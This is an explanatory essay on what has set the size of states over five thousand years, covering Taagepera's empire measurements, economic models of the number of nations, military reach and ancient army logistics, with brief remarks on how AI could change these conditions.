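# What set the size of states in history, and how AI could change it

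## How has the size of states changed over 5,000 years?

The size of a state is the amount of land, or the number of people, under one sovereign government. The largest states grew, with long interruptions, for most of the past five thousand years, but the average state has shrunk since about 1900. States have ranged in size from Tuvalu in the South Pacific, which has ten square miles of land and about eleven thousand people, to the British Empire of the 1920s, which held roughly a quarter of the world's land. Historians, economists and political scientists explain such differences by how far armies could march, how fast messages travelled, how well rulers controlled distant officials, what public goods such as defence cost, and whether people consented to a common government. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change several of these conditions, since governments can use it to gather information,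 watch their own officials and fight.

### States, empires and centralization

*Superstates*, by the public policy scholar Alasdair Roberts (2023), defines a state in the usual way, as a set of institutions, including a leadership, a civil bureaucracy, an army and a police force, with effective control over a defined territory. Denmark and China are both states, though China has 240 times as many people and 230 times as much land.

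"Empire" has a less settled meaning. In *Size and Duration of Empires*, the political scientist Rein Taagepera (1978) applies the word to "any large sovereign political entity whose components are not sovereign", which includes the Soviet Union and the United States as well as Rome. Roberts reserves it for vast states that ruled diverse peoples unevenly and within blurred borders, and holds that none survive. The long-run figures follow Taagepera, so an empire in them is a very large state.

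One state can cover more land than another but have fewer people. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) estimates that around the year 800, Tang China had about 50 million people and the Islamic Caliphate about 34 million, although the Caliphate covered almost three times as much land. The book *More People, Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) extends these measurements and separates "people empires", which form where population is dense, from the thinly populated "area empires" of the steppe nomads. It estimates that in the year 1, the top five empires held half of humanity on a tenth of the land.

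Centralization is the share of decisions that the central government makes instead of local bodies. It can vary independently of a state's size. China and the United States cover nearly the same area today, but Roberts describes China as a centralized authoritarian state and places the federal United States between China and the loosely joined European Union. Large states also differed in this way around AD 100, when Han China covered 6.5 million km² and Rome 4.4 million. The Chinese dynasties ran what Taagepera and Nemčok describe as a harsh central bureaucracy, while Rome kept its bureaucracy small and left much to local authorities.

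A government rules a province directly when it sends in its own salaried officials, and indirectly when it leaves local elites in power on condition that they accept its supremacy. The British did both in India, where their officials ran some provinces while native princes went on governing their own principalities. Indirect rule allowed an empire to be vast and still govern lightly. Roberts points out that ordinary people absorbed into an empire might notice little change, because the same local families still ran their affairs.

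A ruler who governs through subordinates faces an agency problem: it is hard to make them serve him when he cannot see everything they do. A governor who collects the taxes and commands the troops of a province several weeks' ride from the capital can keep the money and use it, along with the troops, to take the province for himself. Taagepera writes that in the earliest empires, governors without tight supervision tended to become independent princes. Chinese rulers later divided authority over each province among three officials who watched one another.

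### How to measure an empire

Taagepera measured the areas of states mostly from maps in historical atlases. He used a planimeter, an instrument that measures the area inside an outline as the user traces it, or laid a grid over the map and counted squares. By 1978 he had growth and decline curves for more than a hundred states, and he told readers to expect an error of about 10 percent in every figure.

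Taagepera conceded that area is a poor measure of power, which is what political scientists care about. But estimating power over five millennia was "pure guessing", and estimating population was not much better. Area tracks power loosely, since a large but powerless empire does not stay large for long. There are exceptions, such as Taagepera's example of the weakening Ottoman Empire, which lost rich, crowded land in the Balkans while its formal territory spread deeper into the Sahara.

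In measuring the area of states, Taagepera dates a conquest from the first year of uninterrupted tribute, even if the conqueror's officials arrived much later or never. He dates a loss from when a province's growing autonomy first becomes noticeable. He excludes spheres of influence outside the official border, and where an empire has no clear edge in desert or forest, he uses the border most atlases draw. His figures therefore measure how far a state's supremacy extended, and they include a good deal of land that nobody from the capital ever administered.

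### Runners, riders and engineers

Taagepera and Nemčok sort 98 major empires into three periods, named for the fastest way of sending a message then available. Twenty are runner empires (3000 to 600 BC), 66 are rider empires (600 BC to AD 1800) and 12 are engineer empires, from the age of the steamship and the telegraph. The table gives Taagepera's areas for some of the record holders and the share each covered of the 133 million km² of dry land outside Antarctica.

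| Period | State | Date | Area (million km²) | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | Egypt, Old Kingdom | c. 2500 BC | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| Runner | Assyria | 660 BC | 1.4 | 1% |
| Rider | Achaemenid Persia | 500 BC | 5.5 | 4% |
| Rider | Islamic Caliphate | 750 | 11 | 8% |
| Rider | Mongol Empire | 1300 | 24 | 18% |
| Engineer | British Empire | 1925 | 35 | 26% |

(Taagepera and Nemčok now put Britain's share at 24 percent, which is within the margin of error.)

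A list of record sizes can only go up, so it exaggerates how steady the growth was. The low points are more informative. In the late 1100s the largest state in the world was the Jurchen empire in northern China, at 2.3 million km², less than half of what Persia had held seventeen centuries before. Genghis Khan's conquests followed within decades, and Taagepera sees no real difference between Mongol and Persian technology and organization. But the minimum size of the world's largest state did rise permanently. It never held much more than 1 million km² until about 650 BC, and has never held less than 2.3 million since about 500 BC. That jump is the clearest break in the series, and Taagepera credits it to faster messages and better ways of delegating power to governors without losing control of them.

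The boundary between the rider and engineer phases is much less certain. In 1978 Taagepera dated the start of the third phase to 1600. In 1997 he placed it between 1600 and 1800 and doubted whether it was a distinct phase at all. The 2024 book uses 1800. The uncertainty is reasonable, because by 1750 Russia held 14 million km² and Spain 12.5 million, each more than the Caliphate, and both still depended on horses and sails.

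Much of the land in the largest empires was nearly empty. The Mongols held vast steppe, and the British held Australian desert and Canadian tundra. Large empires have also not become more durable over time. The median one stayed above half its peak size for 130 years, compared with about 110 for Britain's, and Taagepera finds that the median has not changed over five millennia.

### The effective number of states

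The largest state is only one state. To describe the whole map, Taagepera borrowed a measure that he had helped to devise for counting political parties. Write each state's share of the world's land as a fraction, square the fractions, add them up, and divide 1 by the sum:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If three states hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the land, the squares of their shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing 1 by 0.38 gives about 2.6, so the land is as concentrated as if 2.6 equal states shared it. Three equal states would give 3, and a single world state would give 1.

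Squaring the shares means that small states add very little to the sum, which helps with ancient history, where the unrecorded states are the small ones. Taagepera gives the example of seven states with 53, 17, 9, 9, 8, 3 and 1 percent, for which the effective number is 3.0. Someone who knew only the two largest shares would still get between 2.8 and 3.2, whatever they assumed about the rest. The measure does lose detail, since four states with 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent also give 3.0.

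Before the first states formed, the effective number by area may have been as high as a million. This is a very rough estimate, which assumes bands of about ten people each holding 100 km². The number fell to about 10,000 when the early empires of the Near East, India and China were at their strongest, to about 600 under Achaemenid Persia and to 30 under the Mongols, but between empires it repeatedly rose back towards 1,000. Its lowest value was 9, in 1925, and by 1990 it had risen to 19. The breakup of the Soviet Union raised it to 24 by 1995, when there were about two hundred actual states.

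Taagepera fitted the whole series with an exponential curve, N = 1300e^(−0.0019t), where N is the effective number of states and t is the year AD. On this curve, N halves about every 365 years. The curve fits well over five thousand years (r² = 0.90), but actual values at a given time differ from it by up to a factor of ten, so a century of movement in either direction is weak evidence about the trend. Taagepera and Nemčok extend such curves to a single world state around the year 4600, but warn that projections are not predictions.

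Measured by population rather than land, the effective number of states fell from about a thousand to about 5 by AD 100, when Han China, Rome and the Kushan Empire of Central Asia and northern India together governed more than half of humanity. It has shown no lasting decline since. It returned to 5 after 1800, then rose to 15 by 1995. China accounts for a large part of that rise, because its present territory held 37 percent of the world's people in 1800 but only 21 percent in 1995, as populations elsewhere grew faster. States have therefore been getting bigger in land area for five thousand years, but the share of humanity under the largest governments stopped its lasting growth some nineteen centuries ago.

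### The reversal

Europe had about sixty states in 1816, just after the Napoleonic Wars, many of them small principalities in the middle of the continent. By 1914, after Italy and Germany had unified, only about a third as many remained (Cederman, Girardin and colleagues, *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*). Worldwide, the average area of independent states nearly doubled between 1816 and 1876, then shrank over the twentieth century, according to Lake and O'Mahony's *The Incredible Shrinking State* (2004). Cederman and colleagues plot the same data and find that the average fell by about half in the twentieth century, returning to its level in the early 1800s. They attribute most of the decline to ethnic nationalism.

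The number of states rose accordingly. Roberts counts seventy independent states in 1945 and almost two hundred now, more than sixty of them formed out of the British Empire and fifteen out of the Soviet Union. The median state in 2020 had 8.5 million people, about as many as Switzerland. The mean was closer to 40 million, because India and China pull it up. These averages describe the many small new states but hardly reflect the very large ones, which still exist. Six of the fifteen largest states in history by area, according to Taagepera's 1997 list, are Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia.

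The measured change in average state size depends heavily on whether researchers count colonies as part of the state. Taagepera counts them. If a European state of 0.5 million km² has a colony of 1 million km², the colony's independence turns one state of 1.5 million km² into two that average 0.75 million, so the average halves. Lake and O'Mahony leave colonies out, so in their series the same event raises the average from 0.5 million to 0.75 million km². Their average can fall only if the new states are smaller than the existing average. It did fall, so the decline is not only a result of empires losing their colonies.

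Counting colonies also changes the date of the turning point. Average size stops growing by 1876 or soon after if colonies are excluded, but concentration keeps increasing until 1925 if they are included, because the European powers were still absorbing Africa and parts of Asia between those dates. Dependent states that remained formally independent also complicate the count. Taagepera includes Khiva and Bukhara, two Central Asian protectorates, in tsarist Russia, but he leaves Poland and Mongolia out of the Soviet total because other countries recognized them as states.

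Estimates of the share of the world under European rule differ. Taagepera and Nemčok put it at 64 percent at its peak in 1925, while Roberts writes that European powers asserted control over more than 80 percent around 1910. The higher figure is hard to accept, since the United States and the independent countries of Latin America alone made up more than a fifth of the world's land.

Standard lists of states also leave many out. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership* (v2024) includes a state before 1920 only if it had more than 500,000 people and received diplomatic missions. In *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset*, Griffiths and Butcher (2013) objected that the missions had to be British and French, which excluded entire systems of states in other parts of the world. Their own register listed 363 states since 1816, and its second version, from 2020, lists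 482. Their book, *Before Colonization*, starts with a high number of states in 1816 and follows its decline through the nineteenth century. Many of the missing states, such as Fiji, Korea and Cambodia, "died" under colonial rule and were later "resurrected", in the terms quoted in the Asian Review of Books's review. Some of the twentieth century's new small states were therefore old ones regaining independence. If most of the omitted states were small, the usual series for average state size also starts too high in 1816 and understates the nineteenth-century rise.

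The reversal remains after all these corrections, and oddly, it came when distances were easier to cover than ever before. The telegraph and later the radio cut the time for a message to cross the world from months to hours. By the 1970s, Taagepera noted, even small powers could strike anywhere on earth in fewer days than a pharaoh had needed to get word to his border guards. In 1883 the British historian J.R. Seeley predicted that the railway and the telegraph would lead to states larger than any yet known. If distance was what had kept states small, his prediction should have held over the following century, but the average state lost half its land.

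## What does economic theory say sets the size of a state?

In the most widely used economic theory, the size of a state depends on a trade-off. A larger population can share the cost of one government, but it also disagrees more about what that government should do. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) turned this trade-off into a small mathematical model. In the model, improving the technology of government can make states smaller, which bears directly on Seeley's failed prediction.

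Larger states benefit from economies of scale. A court system, a currency or an army costs less per person when more taxpayers pay for it, and one more citizen can use it without leaving less for the others. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg add in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (2004) that a large state can insure its regions. When Catalonia has a worse recession than the rest of Spain, it receives transfers from the other regions, and in good years it pays transfers to them.

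The loss comes from preference heterogeneity, or disagreement over policy. People who like different food can each buy what they want, but everyone in a state has to have the same foreign policy, legal system and official language. Adding a region to a state usually adds people who would have chosen different policies.

### The best number of states

Alesina and Spolaore imagine the world as a line of length 1, with people spread evenly along it. Each state is a segment of the line with its government at one point. A person's distance from that point stands both for physical distance and for how far the government's policies are from what the person wants. The well-being of someone at distance ℓ from the government is

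U = g(1 − aℓ) + y − t

where y is income and t is tax. The public good that the government provides is worth g to a person living right beside it, and its value falls with distance at the rate a. Every state costs k to run, whatever its size, and its residents split the bill equally. If we count the world's population as 1, the residents of a state covering a tenth of the line pay 10k each.

Suppose a benevolent planner divides the line into N equal states, with each government in the middle of its segment. Each state is 1/N long, so its residents live 1/(4N) from the government on average. The average person then loses ga/(4N) to distance and pays kN in tax. More states mean a smaller loss but a higher tax. The total is lowest where one more state would add as much tax as it saves in distance:

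ga/(4N²) = k, so N = ½√(ga/k)

If ga = 400 and k = 1, the planner wants 10 states. The average person then pays 10 in tax and loses 10 to distance, for a total of 20. A single world state would cut the tax to 1 but raise the loss to 100. With 20 states, the total would be 25.

### What happens when residents choose

No planner draws real borders, so Alesina and Spolaore also ask which borders would last if residents could change them. People at a border may join whichever neighbouring state they prefer, and the border moves with them. States can split or merge only if a majority agrees in each state affected. Citizens then vote on where to put the government, and the median voter's choice is the middle. The resulting number of states is

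N = √(ga/2k)

which is about 14 in the example.

This number of states is also best for people at the borders. They live 1/(2N) from their government, twice the average distance, so they lose ga/(2N) to distance, but they pay the same tax as everyone else. With 10 states, a border resident loses 20 to distance and pays 10 in tax, a total of 30. With 14, the loss falls to 14.3 and the tax rises to 14, which lowers the total to 28.3. The average person's total rises from 20 to 21.1.

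A vote on whether to split a single world state in two shows why a majority can choose too many states. The split replaces one government at the midpoint of the line with two, at one quarter and three quarters of the way along. The half of the population in the outer quarters is now a quarter of the line closer to a government. Each of them gains ga/4, or 100 in the example, and pays k more in tax. People slightly nearer the middle gain almost as much, so a majority favors the split whenever k is below 100. But the average gain is only 50, because people near the midpoint are now further from a government. If k is between 50 and 100, the majority votes for the split even though the extra tax exceeds the average gain.

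The equilibrium size of a state, at which nobody who can move a border gains by moving it, can therefore differ from the best size for its people. In principle, if a split would do more harm than good overall, the centre could pay the borderlands enough to stay and still be better off than if they left. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore 2012) finds such payments fairly rare and gives several reasons. A government cannot easily measure how much a region dislikes its policies. The payments may go from poor regions to rich ones. And once a region has agreed to stay, the centre can stop paying, since taxes are easier to change than borders. Italy dealt with the last problem in its German-speaking province of Bolzano through a 1971 treaty with Austria, which let the International Court of Justice settle disputes.

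Ordinary redistribution from rich to poor is much more common, but it often makes borders less stable because it gives rich regions a reason to leave.

### What happens when rulers choose

Now suppose that rulers draw the borders and keep whatever tax they do not spend on government. The model assumes that they divide the world so as to maximize their combined profit. To stay in power, each ruler must keep a fraction d of his subjects above some minimum level of well-being. The cheapest people to satisfy are those nearest the government, and the furthest of these supporters lives d/(2N) away. The ruler raises taxes until that person is only just satisfied. Each extra state lets rulers charge more, because supporters are closer to their government, but it also costs k. Profit is highest at

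N = √(gad/2k)

With d = 1/8, this gives 5 states, each covering a fifth of the line. In each state, the ruler disregards the views of seven out of eight subjects because they live too far away.

The three formulas differ only in whose distance from the government counts. For the planner it is the average person's distance, under free choice it is the distance of the person at the border, and for the ruler it is the distance of the furthest supporter he needs. A ruler who needs the support of half his subjects chooses 10 states, as the planner does, and one who needs the support of all of them chooses 14. Because rulers who need wider support earn more from smaller, more uniform states, Alesina and Spolaore conclude that democratization leads to secessions, even if nobody votes on borders.

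Governments can also try to make their subjects more alike. Spolaore points out that the autocratic Ottoman government could tolerate very different minorities, while democratization in the past two centuries often came with campaigns to impose one language and culture, through schools and propaganda or by force. In the model, such a campaign makes distance less of a drawback, which allows a larger state.

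### Cheaper government can mean smaller states

All three formulas depend on the ratio of ga to k. The table shows what happens in the example when k or a falls by three quarters.

| Change | Planner | Free choice | Rulers (d = 1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 | 5 |
| k falls by three quarters | 20 | 28 | 10 |
| a falls by three quarters | 5 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| Both fall by three quarters | 10 | 14 | 5 |

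When the fixed cost of a government falls, people save less by sharing one, so small states become affordable. When the burden of distance falls, people tolerate a remote government more easily, so states grow. If both fall in proportion, the size of states doesn't change. Cheaper government alone therefore doesn't mean larger states. Seeley saw that the telegraph would make distance less of a burden, but the result also depended on what happened to the fixed cost, and on whether the burden came mainly from physical distance or from disagreement, since the telegraph could bring orders to a province faster but couldn't make its people like them. AI could lower both the fixed cost and the burden of distance, so its effect on the size of states is uncertain for the same reasons.

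The model predicts that a given state would become more divided if it expanded. This is hard to test by comparing existing states, because their borders may already have adjusted to how divided their populations are, so large states need not be more divided than small ones. Spolaore compares states to houses before modern heating. People in cold climates built small houses because large ones were expensive to heat, and the small houses may still have been colder than the large houses of warm countries.

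### Trade and external threats

Trade matters because a large state is also a large market. If goods cannot cross borders, the residents of a small state can trade only with each other, so independence lowers their income. The size of a state does not affect the size of its market if goods cross borders as easily as they move within them.

Alesina and colleagues measure openness with a number ω, which runs from 0 when no goods cross borders to 1 when borders are costless. Producers in a state of size s then have an effective market of s + (1 − s)ω. With no foreign trade, doubling a state from a tenth of the world to a fifth doubles its market. With ω at 0.5, the same expansion raises it only from 0.55 to 0.6, about 9 percent. Openness removes one of the reasons to put up with a distant government, so the model predicts more and smaller states as trade grows. (Small states also have more reason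 to keep trade open, so causation can run both ways.)

A newer paper, *A Linear Model of Geopolitics* (Li and Zhang, 2026), reaches a similar result in a different way. In its model, trade and borders determine each other. Places lie along a line, and those near the middle have an advantage because they are closer to everyone else. Landowners form states to trade freely within them, but each landowner bears a governance cost that rises with the state's size. Cheaper foreign trade in this model shrinks the state in the middle of the line.

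External threats work in the opposite direction. In Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, people meet at random in pairs, and each pair divides a prize worth 2e. Fellow citizens split it equally. When foreigners meet, there is a probability p of conflict, in which case the shares depend on how much their states spend on defence. A larger state is useful here because its residents meet fewer foreigners and pay less per head for defence. In the notation used above, free choice now gives

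N = √((ga − pe)/2k)

If e = 400, a world without conflict has 14 states, as before, but a one-half probability of conflict reduces the number to 10. The defence spending is wasted for the world as a whole, because every state spends the same amount and each person ends up with half of the prize, as they would have in peace.

A less hostile world can even have more conflicts. If p falls from 0.955 to 0.92, the number of states rises from 3 to 4. More meetings are then between foreigners, so the share of all meetings that end in conflict rises from 64 to 69 percent. This happens only when states are already very large. In the example, a fall in p from one half to zero ends conflict.

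### Friedman's theory of taxation

Twenty years before Alesina and Spolaore, the economist David Friedman explained borders without reference to what citizens want from government. In *A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations* (1977), he argued that territory goes to the ruler who can raise the most revenue from it. Borders therefore end up where they maximize the combined revenue of all rulers, after the cost of collecting it. Spolaore calls this a sort of "Coase theorem" for rulers, after the result that property ends up with whoever values it most if bargaining is easy enough. War can produce the same result as bargaining if the ruler with the most to gain also fights hardest.

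The size of a state then depends on what its ruler taxes. If the main source of revenue is trade, states should be large. For example, if the number of caravans on a trade route is 100 minus the total toll, a ruler who controls the whole route earns the most by charging 50, which lets 50 caravans through and raises 2,500. If five rulers each hold a stretch and set their own tolls, each ignores the revenue that the other four lose when his toll reduces traffic. The tolls add up to 83, only 17 caravans travel, and the five together collect about 1,390. Because the route raises more under one ruler than under five, one ruler should end up controlling it.

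Land cannot move or disappear when a ruler taxes it, so a valley yields the same rent whether one lord holds it or two. Rulers who live on rent therefore gain nothing by combining territories, and the cost of supervising distant tax collectors favours small states. Workers can leave, so a ruler who lives by taxing them wants to make leaving difficult, either by closing the border or by drawing it where the language and culture change, so that emigrants would have to live among strangers. Friedman argued that these predictions fit European history from Roman times onward.

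The two theories disagree about trade. In Alesina and Spolaore's, more trade makes states smaller, because citizens no longer need a large home market. In Friedman's, trade makes states larger when it is a major source of revenue. Both can be right for different periods, depending on whether rulers live off tolls or need the support of people who want access to foreign markets. Friedman's theory also explains why a border should follow a language boundary even when the ruler does not care what his subjects think, which the line model leaves out.

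### Do the assumptions hold?

**Peaceful choice of borders.** Few people have ever been free to move a border by choosing which state to join. *The Number and Size of Nations Revisited* (Radax 2009) quotes the economist Allan Drazen, who thought that cities and counties might make small border adjustments for economic reasons, but that states do not. Changing a national border is hard, so national borders usually move in large jumps.

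The trade-off can still matter when people fight over borders. Spolaore models a union of three regions in which the two outer ones want to leave and the centre fights to keep them. Let f be the fixed cost of government per person in an independent region, and h the loss to each person in the outer regions from living under the centre's policies. If both sides choose how much to spend on weapons, the probability that the union breaks up is

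(h/f − 2/3) / (h/f − 1/3)

This applies when h is more than two thirds of f, since otherwise nobody wants to leave. When h equals f, the population as a whole neither gains nor loses from the union, and the rebels win half the time. When h is twice f, they win 80 percent of the time. So the same two costs that decide a vote also affect the outcome of a war. But strength in this model depends only on spending, so a province across a desert is as easy to hold as one next to the capital.

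In the models where rulers choose the size of states, the prediction that dictators build large ones depends on their being able to ignore or suppress most of the population. Reviewing Alesina and Spolaore's 2003 book *The Size of Nations* for the Independent Institute, Friedman questioned whether a dictator needs to keep only a minority of his subjects content. If any sufficiently unhappy subject might assassinate him, he has to keep all of them above the minimum. Then d is 1, and dictatorship produces the same 14 small states as free choice.

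The basic model assumes that people are spread evenly along a line, and it predicts states of equal size, though real states vary in size. Radax let population density vary along the line and calculated the results by computer. When people cluster towards the middle, the planner wants fewer states. More importantly, the conclusion that free choice produces too many states depends heavily on where people live, and Radax found the pattern from the evenly spread case to be "the exception, not the rule".

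Friedman raises a related objection in a review. If the harm from distance rises faster than distance itself, a small group at the edge of a state may suffer badly but lack the votes to leave, so majority rule could make states too large. It is therefore safer to conclude that voting has no particular tendency to produce the best size than that it always makes states too small.

**Some of the cost of government does not depend on a state's size.** A larger state can spread that cost over more people, and there is some evidence of such savings. Smaller countries spend a larger share of national income on government, and Spolaore cites research that found large savings from size among Japanese municipalities. Friedman was not convinced by the national figures, which showed a statistically significant fall in cost per head in larger countries for schooling but not for defence. Savings from size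 are most plausible in defence, whereas even a small country has many schools. He also pointed out that spending is a poor test, because if defence is cheaper per person in a large state, its citizens may buy more of it and spend just as much.

The model also leaves out the administrative costs of running a large organization, because Alesina and colleagues expect them to matter only for very large countries. That is reasonable for explaining the typical modern state, which is small, but Rome and China did face this problem.

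These costs are easy to add. Suppose a state of size s costs k + ms² to run, so that administration costs more per person as the state grows. The planner's number of states becomes

N = √((ga/4 + m)/k)

With ga = 400, k = 1 and m = 300, the planner would choose 20 states instead of 10. Cheaper government can make states larger or smaller. An invention that makes large bureaucracies easier to run lowers m and makes states larger, while one that makes a basic government cheaper to set up lowers k and makes them smaller.

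In the model, each state has one government with one set of policies. A real state can keep a single army while leaving schools and local taxes to its provinces, which preserves much of the saving from size and avoids some of the disagreement over policy. A large state can therefore last longer if it is less centralized. But decentralization can give separatists the institutions they need to leave, as some scholars argue happened in Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. In one of Spolaore's models, decentralization makes secession less attractive only if it goes far enough, and a small amount can make secession more attractive.

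**Obedient officials.** The model ignores the agency problem by assuming that officials collect the full tax and send it to the ruler. In the example with five rulers, each ruler needs officials to tax his whole territory, including the seven eighths of his subjects whose wishes he ignores. A province whose governor keeps the money adds nothing to the ruler's profit, so the profitable size of a state is smaller than the formula suggests.

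## How far could armies and their supplies reach?

Armies weaken as they move away from home, an effect that Spolaore's model of a war over secession leaves out. They have to feed themselves, protect their supplies and leave garrisons behind. The economist Kenneth Boulding called the rate at which they weaken the loss-of-strength gradient in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). *Proximity, maps and conflict* (Pickering, 2012) quotes his shorter version, "the further, the weaker". *Geography and Technology of Conflict* (Anderton and Carter, 2012) explains that Boulding adapted the idea from economists' models of firms that compete for the customers living between them.

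### Where two powers meet

Suppose two capitals are D kilometres apart. The first state has strength A at home, the second has strength B, and each loses s for every kilometre its army travels. At a point x kilometres from the first capital, the first state's strength is A − sx and the second's is B − s(D − x). The border lies where these are equal:

x = D/2 + (A − B)/(2s)

The border between two equally strong states lies halfway between their capitals. If D is 1,000 km, A is 100, B is 80 and s is 0.05, the border lies 700 km from the stronger capital, where each side has a strength of 65.

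A flatter gradient helps the stronger state. If s falls to 0.02, perhaps because of better roads, the first state still has a strength of 80 when it reaches the other's capital. The second state's strength at home is also 80, so if s falls any further, the second state cannot hold any territory by its own strength. In general, the weaker state keeps some land only if s is greater than (A − B)/D. Boulding would say a state is not "unconditionally viable" if a rival can overpower it even at home.

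A forward base has a similar effect. Suppose the first state builds a depot 400 km from its capital, from which its army can fight at full strength. With s at 0.05, the border moves from 700 km to 900 km. Without the depot, the state would have to raise its home strength from 100 to 120 to move the border that far. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes how Boulding applied this reasoning to the Cold War. He thought the United States would gain more from stationing forces in Europe than from increasing its total power.

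The formula also shows why very large states can be fragile. If the first state's home strength falls by 10, its border retreats by 10/(2s), which is 100 km when s is 0.05 but 250 km when s is 0.02. Easier movement therefore makes borders more sensitive to changes in strength at the centre. The historian Paul Kennedy popularized the term "imperial overstretch" in 1987 for empires that expand beyond what their armies and economies can support. Common examples include Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 and Rome's loss of Dacia and Mesopotamia. The idea is hard to test because almost any empire that lost territory looks overstretched in hindsight. A test would need a measure of strength taken before the losses, and Boulding had concluded by 1989 that such a measure was "virtually impossible".

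### How long a horse can feed itself

Before the railway, much of an army's loss of strength came from food. The historian Donald Engels calculated the supply needs of Alexander the Great's army in a 1978 book on its logistics, and the essay *Transportation as a Constraint* sets out his main figures. A soldier eats about 3 pounds (1.4 kg) of food a day. A horse carries about 200 pounds, but each day it eats 20 pounds, half of which can be roadside grass, and drinks 80 pounds of water. How long it takes to consume its own load therefore depends on how much grass and water are available along the route.

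| Available on the route | Supplies the horse uses from its load each day | Days until the load is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Water and grazing | 10 lb | 20 |
| Water only | 20 lb | 10 |
| Neither | 100 lb | 2 |

These figures assume that the horse carries nothing for anyone else. Soldiers could carry some food too. In ACOUP's *Logistics, How Did They Do It, Part I* (2022), the historian Bret Devereaux describes a reconstruction of Roman equipment in which a 121-pound pack had room for about ten days' rations. Ten soldiers with ten days' food carry 300 pounds and eat 30 pounds a day. If they bring ten horses through country with water but no grazing, they have 2,300 pounds of food and use 230 pounds a day. They still run out after ten days, and bringing more horses would not make the food last longer.

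Supplying the army from a depot in the rear has even less range, because the animals also have to eat on the way back. On a trip of four days each way without grazing, a horse eats 160 pounds of its load and delivers 40. On a trip of five days each way, it delivers nothing. According to Bagnall's (1980) *Review of Alexander the Great and the Logistics of the Macedonian Army*, Engels concluded that an army without motor vehicles could draw supplies by land only from within four days' travel. At the army's usual pace of 15 miles a day, that is 60 miles.

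Wagons carry more, but they need good roads and slow the army down. Devereaux cites the historian Kenneth Chase's calculations for thirty infantrymen who find grass for their horses but no food for themselves. One wagon raises their range from 120 miles to at most 240. They need six wagons to reach about 400 miles, and doubling the range again would take more wagons than men.

The reliability of these limits depends mainly on Engels's 200-pound load. A 1979 review of Engels in the New York Review of Books cited US Army manuals in which a mule carries 250 pounds for 20 to 25 miles a day, and even 400 pounds for 15 miles a day over a month. Those mules were probably larger than Alexander's and had better saddles. The only ancient figure the reviewer knew of, 300 Roman pounds in a Roman price edict, is about 215 modern pounds, close to Engels's. Devereaux allows a mule 290 pounds and only 5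 pounds of barley a day, so with good grazing it could carry enough to feed itself for 57 days. Better animals and pasture could extend an army's range several times over, but an army still couldn't carry enough food for a long war.

Armies had to take most of their food from the places they passed through. Macmillan's *The March of Alexander the Great's Army* gives an estimate of 65,000 people and 15,000 animals. At 3 pounds a day per person and 10 per animal, they would eat 345,000 pounds a day, or more than 1,700 horse loads. (Bagnall thinks Engels overestimated the army's size.) So an army's reach depended on the farms along its route as much as on distance. It could cross a continent if the farmland was well stocked, but it couldn't cross two weeks of desert. It often couldn't return the way it came, because it had already eaten the food there. In 401 BC, a Persian ally warned Greek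 mercenaries stranded near Babylon that they would starve if they went back by the same road. They had found nothing to eat on the last seventeen days of their march there, and had already eaten what there was before that.

This made it harder to keep a conquest than to make one. A province that had just fed an invading army might have little left to feed the army the ruler would need if the province rebelled.

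### Rivers and seas

Ships need no fodder, and their crews are small compared with their cargo. A large merchant ship of Alexander's time carried 400 tons, as much as 4,000 horses could carry and enough to feed his whole army for two days. In 332 BC he crossed the Sinai desert in seven days with a fleet alongside. In the heat each man might have needed 20 pounds of water a day, so without the fleet he might have had to carry 140 pounds of it on top of his weapons. Seven years later Alexander tried the same method along the desert coast of what is now Pakistan and Iran, but the monsoon winds held up the fleet and much of the army died.

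The emperor Diocletian's price edict of AD 301 gives a rough comparison of transport costs. Moving grain 100 miles cost 1 percent of its value by sea, 4.9 percent by river, and either 28 or 56 percent by road, depending on how one reads the edict, according to a passage quoted in Innovation Principles' *long lasting effects of infrastructure* (2009). At these rates, transport would cost as much as the grain after 180 to 360 miles by road, about 2,000 miles by river and 10,000 miles by sea. The edict set legal maximums, which may not match what people paid, but Robinson and Wilson note in *Maritime archaeology and the ancient economy* that the ratios broadly resemble those of other pre-industrial societies, including eighteenth-century France.

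Water transport changed the shape of states as well as their size. The earliest armies could operate only 80 or 90 km from their base, and a circle of that radius covers about 25,000 km². Old Kingdom Egypt was about sixteen times larger, but its people lived along a navigable river. Rome could govern the whole Mediterranean coast partly because shipping a ton of grain from Egypt to Rome cost less than hauling it 50 miles by road.

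### Cavalry and the first very large states

By about 700 BC the Assyrian army, with cavalry and iron weapons, could operate up to 500 km from its bases. The area within an army's reach grows with the square of the distance, and a circle with a 500 km radius covers nearly 800,000 km². Within two centuries Persia held about seven times that area.

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues argue that horse-based warfare led to the rise of such states by making wars more decisive, rather than through its range. In their account, states survived these wars only if they had institutions that let millions of people cooperate, such as professional bureaucracies.

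They tested this with a computer simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. A grid divides the land into squares 100 km across, and every square with farming starts as an independent state. Military technologies start in the squares beside the Eurasian steppe, where nomads rode horses, and spread from neighbour to neighbour. Each square can also gain cooperative institutions, but these are hard to maintain, so it loses them much more easily than it gains them.

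States attack their neighbours. An attacker's power is

P = 1 + βUS

where S is its number of squares, U is the average number of cooperative institutions per square and β is a constant. A defender's power has the same form, plus a bonus for high ground. The attack succeeds with probability

(P_attacker − P_defender) / (P_attacker + P_defender)

or not at all if the defender is stronger. With powers of 6 and 2, the attacker wins half the time. The winner annexes the square and may impose its own institutions there, which is more likely if it has more military technology and less likely in mountains. States can also fall apart. The risk rises with size and falls with the number of cooperative institutions.

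Turchin and colleagues compared their simulation's results with maps at hundred-year intervals showing every state larger than about 100,000 km². They counted how often each of 2,647 farming squares belonged to such a state in each of three eras of a thousand years. The simulation explained 65 percent of the variance in these counts. Without the effect of mountains, it explained 48 percent. It explained 16 percent when military technology had no effect on the spread of institutions, and 17 percent when the technology started in random places instead of beside the steppe.

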